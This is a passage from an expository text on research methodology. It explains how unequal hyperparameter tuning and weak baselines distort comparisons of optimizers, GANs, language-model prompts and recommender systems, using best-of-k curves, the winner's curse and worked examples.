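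Researchers also need not tune every hyperparameter of a method that has many. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a benchmark of optimizers, suggests treating Adam as several optimizers, from an easily tuned one with only a learning rate to tune to a more powerful one that is harder to tune. Teja S and colleagues go further and define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, and they say its designers should supply that distribution. On this view, good default values are part of the method, and only the hyperparameters that need new values on each task use up the budget.

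This is reasonable as long as the defaults come from other tasks. If a method's inventors tune eight of its ten hyperparameters on the test problems and then call those eight fixed, most of their tuning goes uncounted.

### Equal data or equal time

In language modeling today, the choice of unit also matters most when comparing optimizers. AdamW, the standard optimizer, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the whole update so that it has roughly equal strength in every direction. Each step tends to make more progress as a result, but requires extra matrix multiplications.

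Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared the two optimizers on four small transformers, two for language and two for classifying images. They gave each optimizer 23 candidate configurations per model and trained the selected one with five random seeds. The table shows which optimizer had the lower validation loss, averaged over training, and by how much. For language models, the loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

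| Model | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7M parameters | Muon by 3.25% | AdamW by 6.96% |
| Language, 33.6M parameters | Muon by 4.46% | AdamW by 3.38% |
| Images, balanced classes | Muon by 16.98% | Muon by 19.68% |
| Images, unbalanced classes | Muon by 22.44% | Muon by 22.31% |

Muon beat AdamW everywhere when both trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW won on language when both trained for the same amount of time, because Muon processed only 34–47% as much data per second. On images, Muon's advantage per example was large enough to make up for its slower processing.

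The equal-time result depends heavily on the code. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation of Muon on a single processor, and its optimizer steps took more than half of the training time. They cite work on a model with 8 billion parameters in which the slowdown was much smaller, and they warn against applying their time rankings to large models. The equal-data result doesn't depend on speed, but a developer can't use it to estimate how long training will take.

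Muon received far more tuning time than AdamW, even though both had the same number of candidates, because at those speeds a Muon trial of the same length took two to three times as long. But Muon's results worsened more when there were fewer candidates to choose from. With one candidate picked at random, its loss averaged 13.7% higher than with the best of the 23, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten candidates, both figures were below 1%. The team also picked configurations by their results at equal data and used the same ones for the comparison at equal time. A search for the best result in a fixed number of hours might have chosen others.

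### How speedups shrink

Many papers on new optimizers report that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this speedup to a weak baseline. Several of the papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the papers reported for their new optimizers.

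Using identical settings for all the optimizers would not have been fair either, because AdamW worked best with a weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimizer, needed about 0.6. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned 11 optimizers separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. Like Melis's team, they searched equally thoroughly for each optimizer and let the number of trials vary.

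They then measured speedup by how much training data each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens (words or pieces of words). If a new optimizer reached some loss with D tokens and AdamW would need 1.3D according to the curve, the speedup was 1.3. They compared only finished runs, because the optimizers' ranking could change late in training as the learning rate fell.

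No optimizer exceeded a speedup of 1.4. The best ones, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices, and their speedup fell to about 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The earlier claim closest to these measurements was a speedup of 1.4, from a paper on the optimizer SOAP that had tuned its baseline independently. The speedups may be smaller in practice, because comparing optimizers by tokens leaves out the extra work in each step. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code keeps this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel most of a speedup of 1.1.

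The decline with size is in dispute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model and used scaling rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for the larger ones. When they instead left the new optimizers' settings unchanged as the models grew, the new optimizers were poorly tuned and the speedup quickly disappeared.

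Small errors in tuning matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute, then for small changes

ΔC/C ≈ −(1/α) · ΔL/L.

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate could create or hide the whole speedup in question.

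The two studies also differ in what they hold equal. Qiu and colleagues matched compute but didn't count the optimizer's own operations, an omission that favors the matrix-based methods. They used batches of about 0.12 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Smaller batches should, if anything, make Muon perform worse, so batch size is unlikely to explain its better results in Qiu and colleagues' study.

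The tuning of the largest models is a more likely explanation. Neither team had the compute to repeat its full search for every optimizer at that size. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models and checked the prediction for AdamW alone, with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues tested all four optimizers on their larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and none of the changes improved the result. This check is coarser but covers the new methods as well as the baseline. A full search for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters in Wen's set-up would show whether its advantage really shrinks with size or whether its predicted settings were wrong.

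## Reporting results against the tuning budget: GANs

The ranking of two methods can change with the number of tuning trials, so researchers can report the expected best score at every budget up to the largest one they ran. Readers can then compare the methods at their own budget. Lucic and colleagues argued for reporting results this way in their comparison of GANs, whose scores depend heavily on tuning.

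### How GANs work and how researchers score them

A GAN consists of two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In the original minimax version, the generator minimizes the average of log(1 − D) over its own images. This loss gives the generator little to learn from when the discriminator easily spots the fakes, so the inventors also proposed a non-saturating loss, −log D. When D is 0.01, a small rise in D lowers the non-saturating loss about 100 times as much as it lowers the minimax loss.

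Many later variants changed the loss again. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability, and clips its weights to small values so that its output can't change too abruptly. WGAN-GP replaces the clipping with a gradient penalty, which pushes the slope of the discriminator's output toward 1. DRAGAN applies a similar penalty around the real images but keeps the probabilities. LSGAN uses squared errors. BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it.

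A generated image has no correct answer to check it against, so researchers compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and takes the numbers from one of its inner layers. With μ for the mean of these numbers, Σ for their covariance, and r and g for real and generated,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

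If the layer produced only one number per image, the FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generator that makes convincing images of only a few kinds has too small a spread, which raises its FID. A lower FID is better, but even real images score above zero. When Lucic's team compared samples of training images with test images, the FID averaged 1.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 5.19 on CIFAR-10. FID can't detect copying, so a generator that had memorized its training images would get an excellent score.

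### The best-of-k score

A researcher who has run a random search with N trials may want to know what a smaller search, with k trials, would have achieved on average. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) estimate this without further training by treating the smaller search as k random draws from the N scores.

Sort the scores from best to worst. There are N − i + 1 scores at position i or below, so the chance that all k draws come from this group is ((N − i + 1)/N)ᵏ. The chance that they all come from below position i is ((N − i)/N)ᵏ. Subtracting one from the other gives the chance that the best draw is the score at position i:

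P(best is score i) = ((N − i + 1)/N)ᵏ − ((N − i)/N)ᵏ.

The best-of-k score is the average of all N scores, weighted by these probabilities. For example, take four trials with FIDs of 60, 64, 70 and 90. With k = 1, each has a probability of 1/4, and the expected score is 71. With k = 2, the probabilities are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected score is

(7 × 60 + 5 × 64 + 3 × 70 + 1 × 90)/16 = 65.

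A second trial therefore improves the expected FID by six points, although the method hasn't changed.

This formula is slightly pessimistic because it can draw the same trial twice, which wastes a draw. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that it makes methods look worse than they are on average, and give an unbiased version that never draws a trial twice. The chance that score i is the best then becomes C(N − i, k − 1)/C(N, k), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. These are the two curves for the four FIDs:

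| Trials (k) | Repeats allowed | No repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 60.0 |

Both versions assume that trials are independent, as they are in random search. Bayesian optimization chooses each trial based on earlier scores, so shuffling its scores does not reproduce what a shorter search would have done.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

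The same reasoning shows how large a gain a researcher can get from tuning alone. Imagine two identical methods whose scores across configurations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, where higher is better. The expected best of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 5 lies 1.16 above it. If the "new" method gets 50 trials and the "baseline" gets 5, the expected gap is

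2 × (2.25 − 1.16) ≈ 2.2 points.

The new method, with its 50 trials, will also win most of the time. Each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the new method wins with probability 50/55, or 91%. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores. Running the comparison on several datasets would not expose the problem, because the new method would probably win on most of them.

Extra trials bring diminishing returns. Going from 5 trials to 50 adds 2.2 points in this example, and going from 50 to 500 adds only about 1.6. A baseline with very few trials is therefore a bigger problem than a moderate difference between two large budgets.

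### The GAN reassessment

Lucic and colleagues compared seven GANs and a variational autoencoder (VAE), another type of image generator, on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photos of celebrities). All the GANs used the same network design, except that BEGAN's discriminator had to be an autoencoder, which the team built to a similar size.

For each method and dataset, the team trained 100 random configurations, or 3,200 in all. They varied the learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², a momentum setting, the number of discriminator updates per generator update, and whether the discriminator used batch normalization. WGAN, WGAN-GP and DRAGAN each had one additional hyperparameter and BEGAN had two, which put these methods at a disadvantage under an equal budget. Like Teja S and colleagues, Lucic's team considered this fair because practitioners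 face the same disadvantage. They then retrained each winning configuration 50 times with different random seeds. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor.

Tuning greatly improved WGAN's results. With the recommended settings, its FID was 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. With the best settings from the search, it averaged 55.2 and 41.3. The 99-point improvement on CIFAR-10 is about three times the gap between the best and worst tuned GANs on that dataset.

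The team also plotted the expected lowest FID against the number of trials. No method was best at every budget, and a "bad" method with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. In the earlier example, a method that scored 3 points lower in every configuration would have FIDs of 57, 61, 67 and 87. With one trial each, the expected FID would be 68 for this better method and 71 for the original one. A second trial would lower the original method's expected lowest FID to 65, which is 3 points below the better method's score with one trial.

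### Are the GANs equal?

Lucic and colleagues concluded that nearly all the methods can reach similar FIDs with enough tuning, and said they had no evidence that any consistently beats the original non-saturating GAN. Their results support a weaker conclusion. The table gives the mean FID over the reruns of each winner, excluding outliers.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
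| Minimax GAN | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

On CelebA, WGAN-GP scores 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0, where lower is better. On MNIST the order reverses, with 20.3 for WGAN-GP and 6.8 for the non-saturating GAN. Both differences are large. The standard deviations between reruns on CelebA were only 1.0 and 3.3 points, so someone generating faces with this network had a good reason to choose WGAN-GP. The lack of a consistent winner means that the best choice depends on the data, not that the methods perform equally well.

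Even the claim about consistency is debatable. WGAN has a lower mean FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets. The gap of 0.1 on MNIST could easily be chance, but the gaps of 3.3 to 13.7 on the other three are several times larger than chance would produce between averages of 50 reruns. But the reruns measure only how much one winning configuration varies between seeds. Another random search might have found a better or worse configuration, and the table doesn't include that uncertainty.

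WGAN's advantage also depended on having the budget for a full search. In a second experiment, Lucic's team used the results on Fashion-MNIST to narrow the search ranges, then tried 50 configurations from those ranges on each dataset. The ranges for the non-saturating GAN worked well on the other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive to the change. Someone who can't run a new search for each dataset may therefore do better with the older non-saturating GAN.

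The ranking also depends on the score used. The team made a dataset of simple triangle pictures to estimate how many of each method's generated images were valid and how much of the variety of triangles they covered. WGAN and the non-saturating GAN did well on both measures. BEGAN did poorly, although its FID on CelebA was the second best.

The study has a weakness: the team used FID against test images to choose configurations and decide when to stop training. As in the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, this probably inflated the scores more than it changed the ranking, because the team treated every method alike. The reruns also removed much of the luck in the original search, because the team reported an average over new seeds instead of the best run's score.

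### Changes that helped, and what the study held fixed

Some modifications did make GANs easier to tune. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) tested the gradient penalty and spectral normalization. Spectral normalization divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Kurach and colleagues used deeper networks and larger images than the earlier study. For each dataset, they tried 24 combinations of settings from published papers and 240 more found by Bayesian optimization.

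They then simulated a practitioner who tries the published settings before searching for new ones, and averaged the best FID at each budget over 1,000 simulations. In one comparison, a GAN with the gradient penalty needed at least six trials to get an FID below 100, while one with spectral normalization got a better score with two. Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization when the budget is small, and adding the gradient penalty when it is larger. A table of best scores would not have supported such specific advice. But these budgets measure only the tuning that a user of the method has to do, and exclude the effort earlier researchers put into finding the published settings.

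The study also found that FID scores can differ by more than 10% depending on whether researchers compute them against training or test images and how many images they use, which is a new reason not to copy baseline scores. Kurach and colleagues say the 2017 study found no statistically significant difference between the newer GANs and the non-saturating one, which is a stronger claim than that study's table supports.

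Major advances in image generation soon came from changing what Lucic's team had held fixed. BigGAN relied on much larger-scale training, and StyleGAN on a new generator design. Kurach and colleagues left both kinds of change for future work. Lucic's team had warned that larger networks could improve every method and might widen the differences between them. Their results are good evidence about losses on one small network, but they could not show how much better GANs would become.

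### What papers should report

Dodge and colleagues applied the best-of-k score to language tasks and found that which model scored higher often depended on the tuning budget. In one test, they gave logistic regression and a convolutional network 50 trials each on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below 10 trials, and the network did for larger ones. The best logistic regression configuration reached 39.8% and the best network configuration 40.5%, so someone who saw only these two numbers would pick the network. Each trial took 1.6 seconds on a CPU for logistic regression and 39 seconds on a GPU for the network.

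Best-of-k curves can also reveal unequal tuning in published papers. A 2018 paper introduced DGEM, a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that it beat three older models. Dodge and colleagues retuned all four and checked how many trials each needed before its expected score matched the published one. The simplest baseline needed 2 trials and DGEM needed 20. This suggests that the original researchers tuned DGEM harder, although the counts depend on the search space, which Dodge's team had to choose because the paper didn't report one. With a larger budget, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the leader changed with the budget. Matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, took 55 trials and 18 days on a GPU.

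Such detective work would be unnecessary if papers reported their tuning. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search ranges. Dodge and colleagues propose a checklist that asks for

- the computing hardware and the average runtime of each method
- the data splits, the code, and a validation score for every test score
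- the search range of each hyperparameter and the winning configuration
- the number of trials, how the researchers chose them, and the selection metric
- the expected validation score as a function of the number of trials.

When tuning budgets differ and the method with the smaller budget wins, the result is still informative, because more trials would only strengthen it. For example, a new method that beats a heavily tuned baseline after only a few trials of its own has passed a harder test than if both had been tuned equally. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

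Recent work in other fields confirms that rankings still depend on tuning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested ten algorithms that learn to act from recorded behavior, with about 200 trials for most algorithm-dataset pairs. They also ran the original code with published settings on 49 datasets. One algorithm, BCQ, was ahead of another, IQL, with those settings, but IQL overtook it after tuning.

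### How many trials a curve needs

The curve is an estimate, and it is least reliable at the right-hand end, where it depends mostly on the one or two best trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM, using 25 trials of each, then repeated the analysis with a different 25. One pair of curves showed the LSTM overtaking the simple network and the other did not, and nothing in the curves indicated that the comparison was unreliable.

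The usual remedy, bootstrapping, resamples the existing trials to estimate how much the result varies. Lucic's team did this with 5,000 resamples. But a resample can never contain a score better than the best one already found, so bootstrapping understates how much the result of a new search might differ. In simulations with 50 trials, Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true best-of-k score only about 70% of the time by k = 20.

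Lourie and colleagues instead place bounds on how likely a single trial is to reach each score and convert them into bounds for k trials. Suppose the bounds for reaching a certain accuracy are 10% and 30%. The chance that at least one of ten trials reaches it is then between 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Doing this for all scores at once gives a band around the whole curve. Their rule of thumb grades the evidence for a difference by how the bands compare over a substantial part of the budget range. The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap. With 48 trials of each model, they found strong evidence at every budget that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor DeBERTa. A modest number of trials can therefore establish a clear improvement, though a small one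 may need far more.

### The winner's curse

Part of a best-of-k score is luck that won't carry over to new data. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. It arises in hyperparameter tuning and in any other process that keeps the best of several noisy results.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. If K candidates have measured scores with standard deviation σ, and a share h² of their variance comes from real differences, then the winner's score is too high by an average of

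(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K,

where κ_K is the expected best of K draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example of the two identical methods, the 2.2-point gap would vanish on new data if all the variation were luck. If half of the variance were real, 1.1 points would remain. That remaining gain is useful to anyone who deploys the tuned model, but it still comes from the tuning budget and not from the method.

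Keeping only the changes that appear to help makes this worse. If a change truly lowers a model's score by 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of about half a point in those cases. Researchers who try many ideas and publish the successful ones select results in the same way.

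Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the winner's curse in 11 open-weight language models. They tuned the prompts instead of training the models, using two search procedures and mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They then tested a shortlist of prompts on a separate set of questions. Using this set both to pick the best prompt and to report its score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, averaged over models and budgets.

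However, this range probably overstates the role of luck. The reference is a weighted average over the whole shortlist, but a prompt that is 10 points more accurate gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average. A winner that is truly better than average will exceed it without any luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules. They also repeatedly split the questions, picking the winner on one part and scoring it on the rest. The average scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they picked and scored on the same questions, and this difference is a better estimate of the winner's curse here.

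An error of that size matters when gains are small. On mathematics, the model GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt. The best tuned prompt appeared to raise this to 25.7%, but winning prompts averaged between 24.5% and 24.8% on separate questions, so tuning had apparently made the model slightly worse. Leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model was probably lucky in which questions the benchmark contains. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates in one example that the winning score was 0.9 points too high. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, since the luck comes from the limited number of questions.

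Very large searches can even make results worse. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, found that the average result of random search peaked at 500 to 750 configurations and was slightly lower at 4,000, because the larger searches had overfitted the validation data. The best validation score never falls as the budget grows, so a plot of validation scores alone would not show the decline. Researchers can reveal it by also plotting the test score of the configuration selected at each budget.

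## Choosing which baselines to run: recommender systems

The reassessments of metric learning, language models and GANs mostly retuned methods that earlier papers had compared. In recommender systems, many papers compared a new neural network with other recent networks and left out simpler methods, some from the 1990s, that would have beaten it. Equal tuning doesn't fix such a comparison, because every method in it may be weak.

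### Simple ways to recommend

Most of these papers study top-n recommendation. The system uses each user's past choices, such as films watched or articles saved, to rank the remaining items, and shows the user the first n. To test it, researchers hide some of each user's choices and check how high the system ranks them. With one hidden item per user, the hit rate at 5 is the percentage of users whose hidden item is ranked in the top five.

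Nearest-neighbor methods are among the oldest. The item-based version, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those the user already has, and treats two items as similar if the same people chose both. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, write the similarity of items i and j as

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h),

where r_i has one entry per user, 1 if the user chose item i and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts the people who chose both items. The shrink term h is a hyperparameter that lowers the similarity of items with few users. Suppose that one person chose two obscure items and nobody else chose either. With h = 0, their similarity is 1, the maximum, while two popular items with 100 users each, 80 of them in common, get only 0.8. With h = 10, the obscure pair falls to 0.09 and the popular pair to 0.73, a more sensible order. The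 other main hyperparameter is the number of neighbors to consider. UserKNN works the same way with similar users instead of similar items.

Matrix factorization learns an embedding for every user and every item, and predicts

score(u, i) = b + b_u + b_i + Σ p_uf · q_if, for f from 1 to d.

Here b is a constant, b_u and b_i adjust for the user and the item, and p_u and q_i are their embeddings, each with d numbers. The sum is the dot product of the two embeddings, which is large when they point the same way.

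Other simple methods include RP³β, which takes random walks from a user to one of their items, then to another user who chose that item, then to one of that user's items. It ranks items by how likely a walk is to end at them, with a correction for popularity. Linear models, such as SLIM and EASE, predict each item from a weighted sum of the user's other items. The simplest method, TopPopular, recommends the most popular items to everyone.

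### What the new methods had left out

In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema's team searched four conference series for papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural methods for top-n recommendation. They found 18 and could rerun 7. Nearest-neighbor and graph methods, tuned with 35 trials each, often beat 6 of those 7 neural methods.

For the 2021 extension, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues covered six conference series and found 26 papers. They counted twelve (46%) as reproducible, meaning that the paper had working code and at least one public dataset. For three of the twelve, they still couldn't obtain exactly the published numbers. They gave each baseline 50 trials of Bayesian optimization, the first 15 at random. In all, they trained 41,000 models, which took 253 days of computing time.

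One of the twelve methods, the Collaborative Memory Network (CMN), had beaten every rival in its 2018 paper, including an ItemKNN without a shrink term. The 2019 study gives these hit rates at 5, in percent:

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopPopular | 18.0 | 16.7 | 54.3 |
| UserKNN | 82.1 | 68.9 | 35.1 |
| ItemKNN, tuned | 81.2 | 69.7 | 38.2 |
| RP³β | 82.3 | 70.2 | 35.1 |
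| CMN | 80.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 |

On the first two datasets, CMN loses to all three personalized methods in the table by less than two points. On Epinions it beats all three, but TopPopular, which the original paper did not include, beats CMN by 12 points. A few items dominate that dataset, and CMN tends to recommend more popular items than the nearest-neighbor and graph methods do, which probably explains its lead over them.

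In the 2021 study, nearest-neighbor and similarly simple methods outperformed 8 of the 12 neural methods, which is the figure in the introduction. Including linear models and matrix factorization among the baselines raises the number to 11, the figure in the abstract. The remaining method, Mult-VAE, was clearly better than all the non-neural baselines on only one dataset. Two of the other 11, CDL and CVAE, won on a very sparse dataset with one training choice per user. Both are early methods that also use the text or attributes of items.

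CDL and CVAE also show how weak baselines spread. The CVAE paper reported that CVAE outperformed CDL, and the reassessment confirmed this. On one version of CiteULike-a, CVAE found 8.1% of the hidden items in its first 50 recommendations and CDL found 5.8%. Neither paper had tested a nearest-neighbor method that compares only the items' attributes, which found 19.9%. Neural Collaborative Filtering, a 2017 method, then became the standard baseline for most of the later networks, although it too had failed to beat simple methods consistently.

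The older methods are appealing partly because they are fast. NeuMF, the main version of Neural Collaborative Filtering, took four hours to train on a dataset of a million film ratings, while EASE took about 12 seconds and was more accurate. EASE appeared in 2019, so earlier researchers could not have included it, but someone choosing a method today should.

### New settings for the old methods, old settings for the new

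These studies are not fully equal-budget reassessments, because Ferrari Dacrema's team tuned every baseline afresh but kept the inventors' reported best settings for 11 of the 12 neural methods. They argued that the best settings should be the same because they used the same datasets and evaluation procedures. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, they promised to retune the neural methods later, but in 2021 they retuned only one.

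The defense fails if the inventors tuned poorly, if they reported one configuration for several datasets, or if the reassessment changes something important, such as how the data is split. Ferrari Dacrema's team had to make a new split when inventors had not shared theirs. The team also stopped training when validation scores stopped improving, instead of using the original training lengths, which some inventors had chosen by looking at test results. The inventors' learning rates may not suit the new training lengths.

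The exception was SpectralCF, which did well only on the dataset for which its inventors had provided the training and test split. The popular items in that test set differed sharply from those in the training set, a difference that a random split would almost never produce. When the team made new random splits and retuned SpectralCF, it did worse than TopPopular.

A later reassessment shows how much the asymmetry can matter. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined networks that try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as a gift or a way to pass the time. The inventors of one network, DGCF, had released a single configuration, which Shehzad's team ran on all three datasets. Another group had retuned DGCF, and their settings gave similar results in the original code. The scores are recall at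 20, the percentage of hidden items in the first 20 recommendations:

| Method | Gowalla | Yelp 2018 | Amazon Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF, published | 17.9 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| DGCF, inventors' settings | 13.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| DGCF, retuned | 17.3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| RP³β, tuned | 18.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

With its inventors' settings, DGCF trails the older method RP³β by 5 points on Gowalla. Retuning shrinks the gap to 1 point. RP³β still wins on all three datasets, but a study that used only the inventors' settings would have greatly overstated the older method's advantage.

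A new method run with its inventors' settings isn't necessarily undertuned, but no one knows how many trials the inventors ran to choose those settings. The 2019 and 2021 studies are therefore better at refuting the published evidence of progress than at ranking the methods. Tuning the new methods as thoroughly as the baselines could take a lot of computing time. One of the twelve methods took almost five days to train once, so 50 trials would take about 250 days, nearly as much computing time as the whole 2021 study.

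Running many baselines creates another asymmetry, a winner's curse that favors the old methods. Shehzad's team used six baselines and judged each new method by whether at least one of them beat it. If only luck separated the seven methods, at least one baseline would beat the new method 6/7 of the time, or 86%. A reassessor can avoid this by choosing the best baseline on validation data and comparing only that one with the new method on the test set. Luck probably doesn't explain DGCF's defeat, since the same baseline beat it on every dataset.

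### Why a known baseline is still hard to run

Researchers also need to know how to run the baselines they choose. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) studied MovieLens 10M, a collection of ten million film ratings. Methods predict the ratings and are scored by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower scores are better.

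For five years, researchers had reported steady progress on this dataset. Their tables listed an RMSE of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization, which averages over many plausible embeddings, and 0.7634 for the best new method. When Rendle's team ran the Bayesian baseline themselves, it matched the best new method, with an RMSE of 0.7633. Adding the date of each rating, a technique from the late 2000s, lowered the error to 0.7587.

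They reduced the error to 0.7485 by also using lists of the films each user had rated and the users who had rated each film. These results are less clean because each user's list included films from the test set, though not their ratings. Rendle and colleagues say that removing this information increased the error only slightly.

The earlier papers had followed the usual advice. Many reported standard deviations, and one gave 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline. But the poor set-up had made that baseline's result about 0.056 worse, which is about 140 times the standard deviation. Repeated runs can't reveal a bad set-up, and sharing code only reproduces the mistake. Even a hyperparameter search can miss it if the best value lies outside the search range, or if nobody thought to vary the part that was wrong, such as how the data was shuffled.

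The published tables listed two baselines, RSVD and Biased MF, at 0.8256 and 0.803. According to Rendle's team, these are essentially the same method, so the gap could come only from how researchers had run it.

The Netflix Prize, a public contest from 2006 to 2009 to improve the company's rating predictions, had produced better baselines. Contestants gained by improving any method, old or new, so many teams worked on plain matrix factorization. Its error on the contest's public test fell from 0.9094 in an early paper to 0.8985. Running the same kind of model better thus reduced error by 0.011, slightly more than the contest's leading result improved between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Academic researchers have less reason to improve old methods this way because a better score for an old method is hard to publish.

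Rendle and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop running many baselines from scratch for each paper and rely on standard benchmarks where the whole community has tuned the baselines. Ferrari Dacrema's team instead emphasizes running a wide range of baselines and tuning them for each paper. Where a benchmark has a long history, researchers can combine the two approaches by first checking that a baseline matches the best score anyone has obtained with it on that benchmark, then using it on data where no such score exists.

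### Taking out the novel part

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* became influential for replacing the dot product in matrix factorization with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network that can learn its own way of combining a user's embedding with an item's. The paper argued that the dot product was too simple a way to combine them. The paper's NeuMF model adds a weighted dot product to the MLP.

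*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) put the dot product back, kept the original data, the same kind of loss and the same way of sampling items that users had not chosen, and tuned the model on validation data. The dot-product model's hit rate at 10 was 72.9% on MovieLens and 89.0% on Pinterest, compared with 70.9% and 87.8% for NeuMF in Ferrari Dacrema's reassessment. It also did better than the figures in the original NeuMF paper at every embedding size and on both metrics, with one exception. Those original figures were probably too high, because the best training iteration had been chosen on the test set.

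Ferrari Dacrema's team had also run matrix factorization on these data, with a different training algorithm, and got 71.1% and 87.6%. These scores were 1.8 and 1.3 points below what specialists in the method achieved, even though the team had set out to tune baselines properly. Rendle and Krichene's team never retuned NeuMF, and they concede that its scores could also be lower than specialists would get.

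The original paper had in fact included something close to the right baseline, a weighted dot product:

score(u, i) = σ( Σ w_f · p_uf · q_if ),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It did much worse than Rendle's version, and the extra weights w may be partly responsible. To prevent overfitting, training penalizes large embeddings. But if one halves every number in p and q and multiplies w by four, the score stays the same and the penalty on the squared embeddings falls to a quarter. Unless there is also a penalty on w, training can escape the restriction this way. A baseline that appears to be the new method without its novel part can therefore carry a defect of its own.

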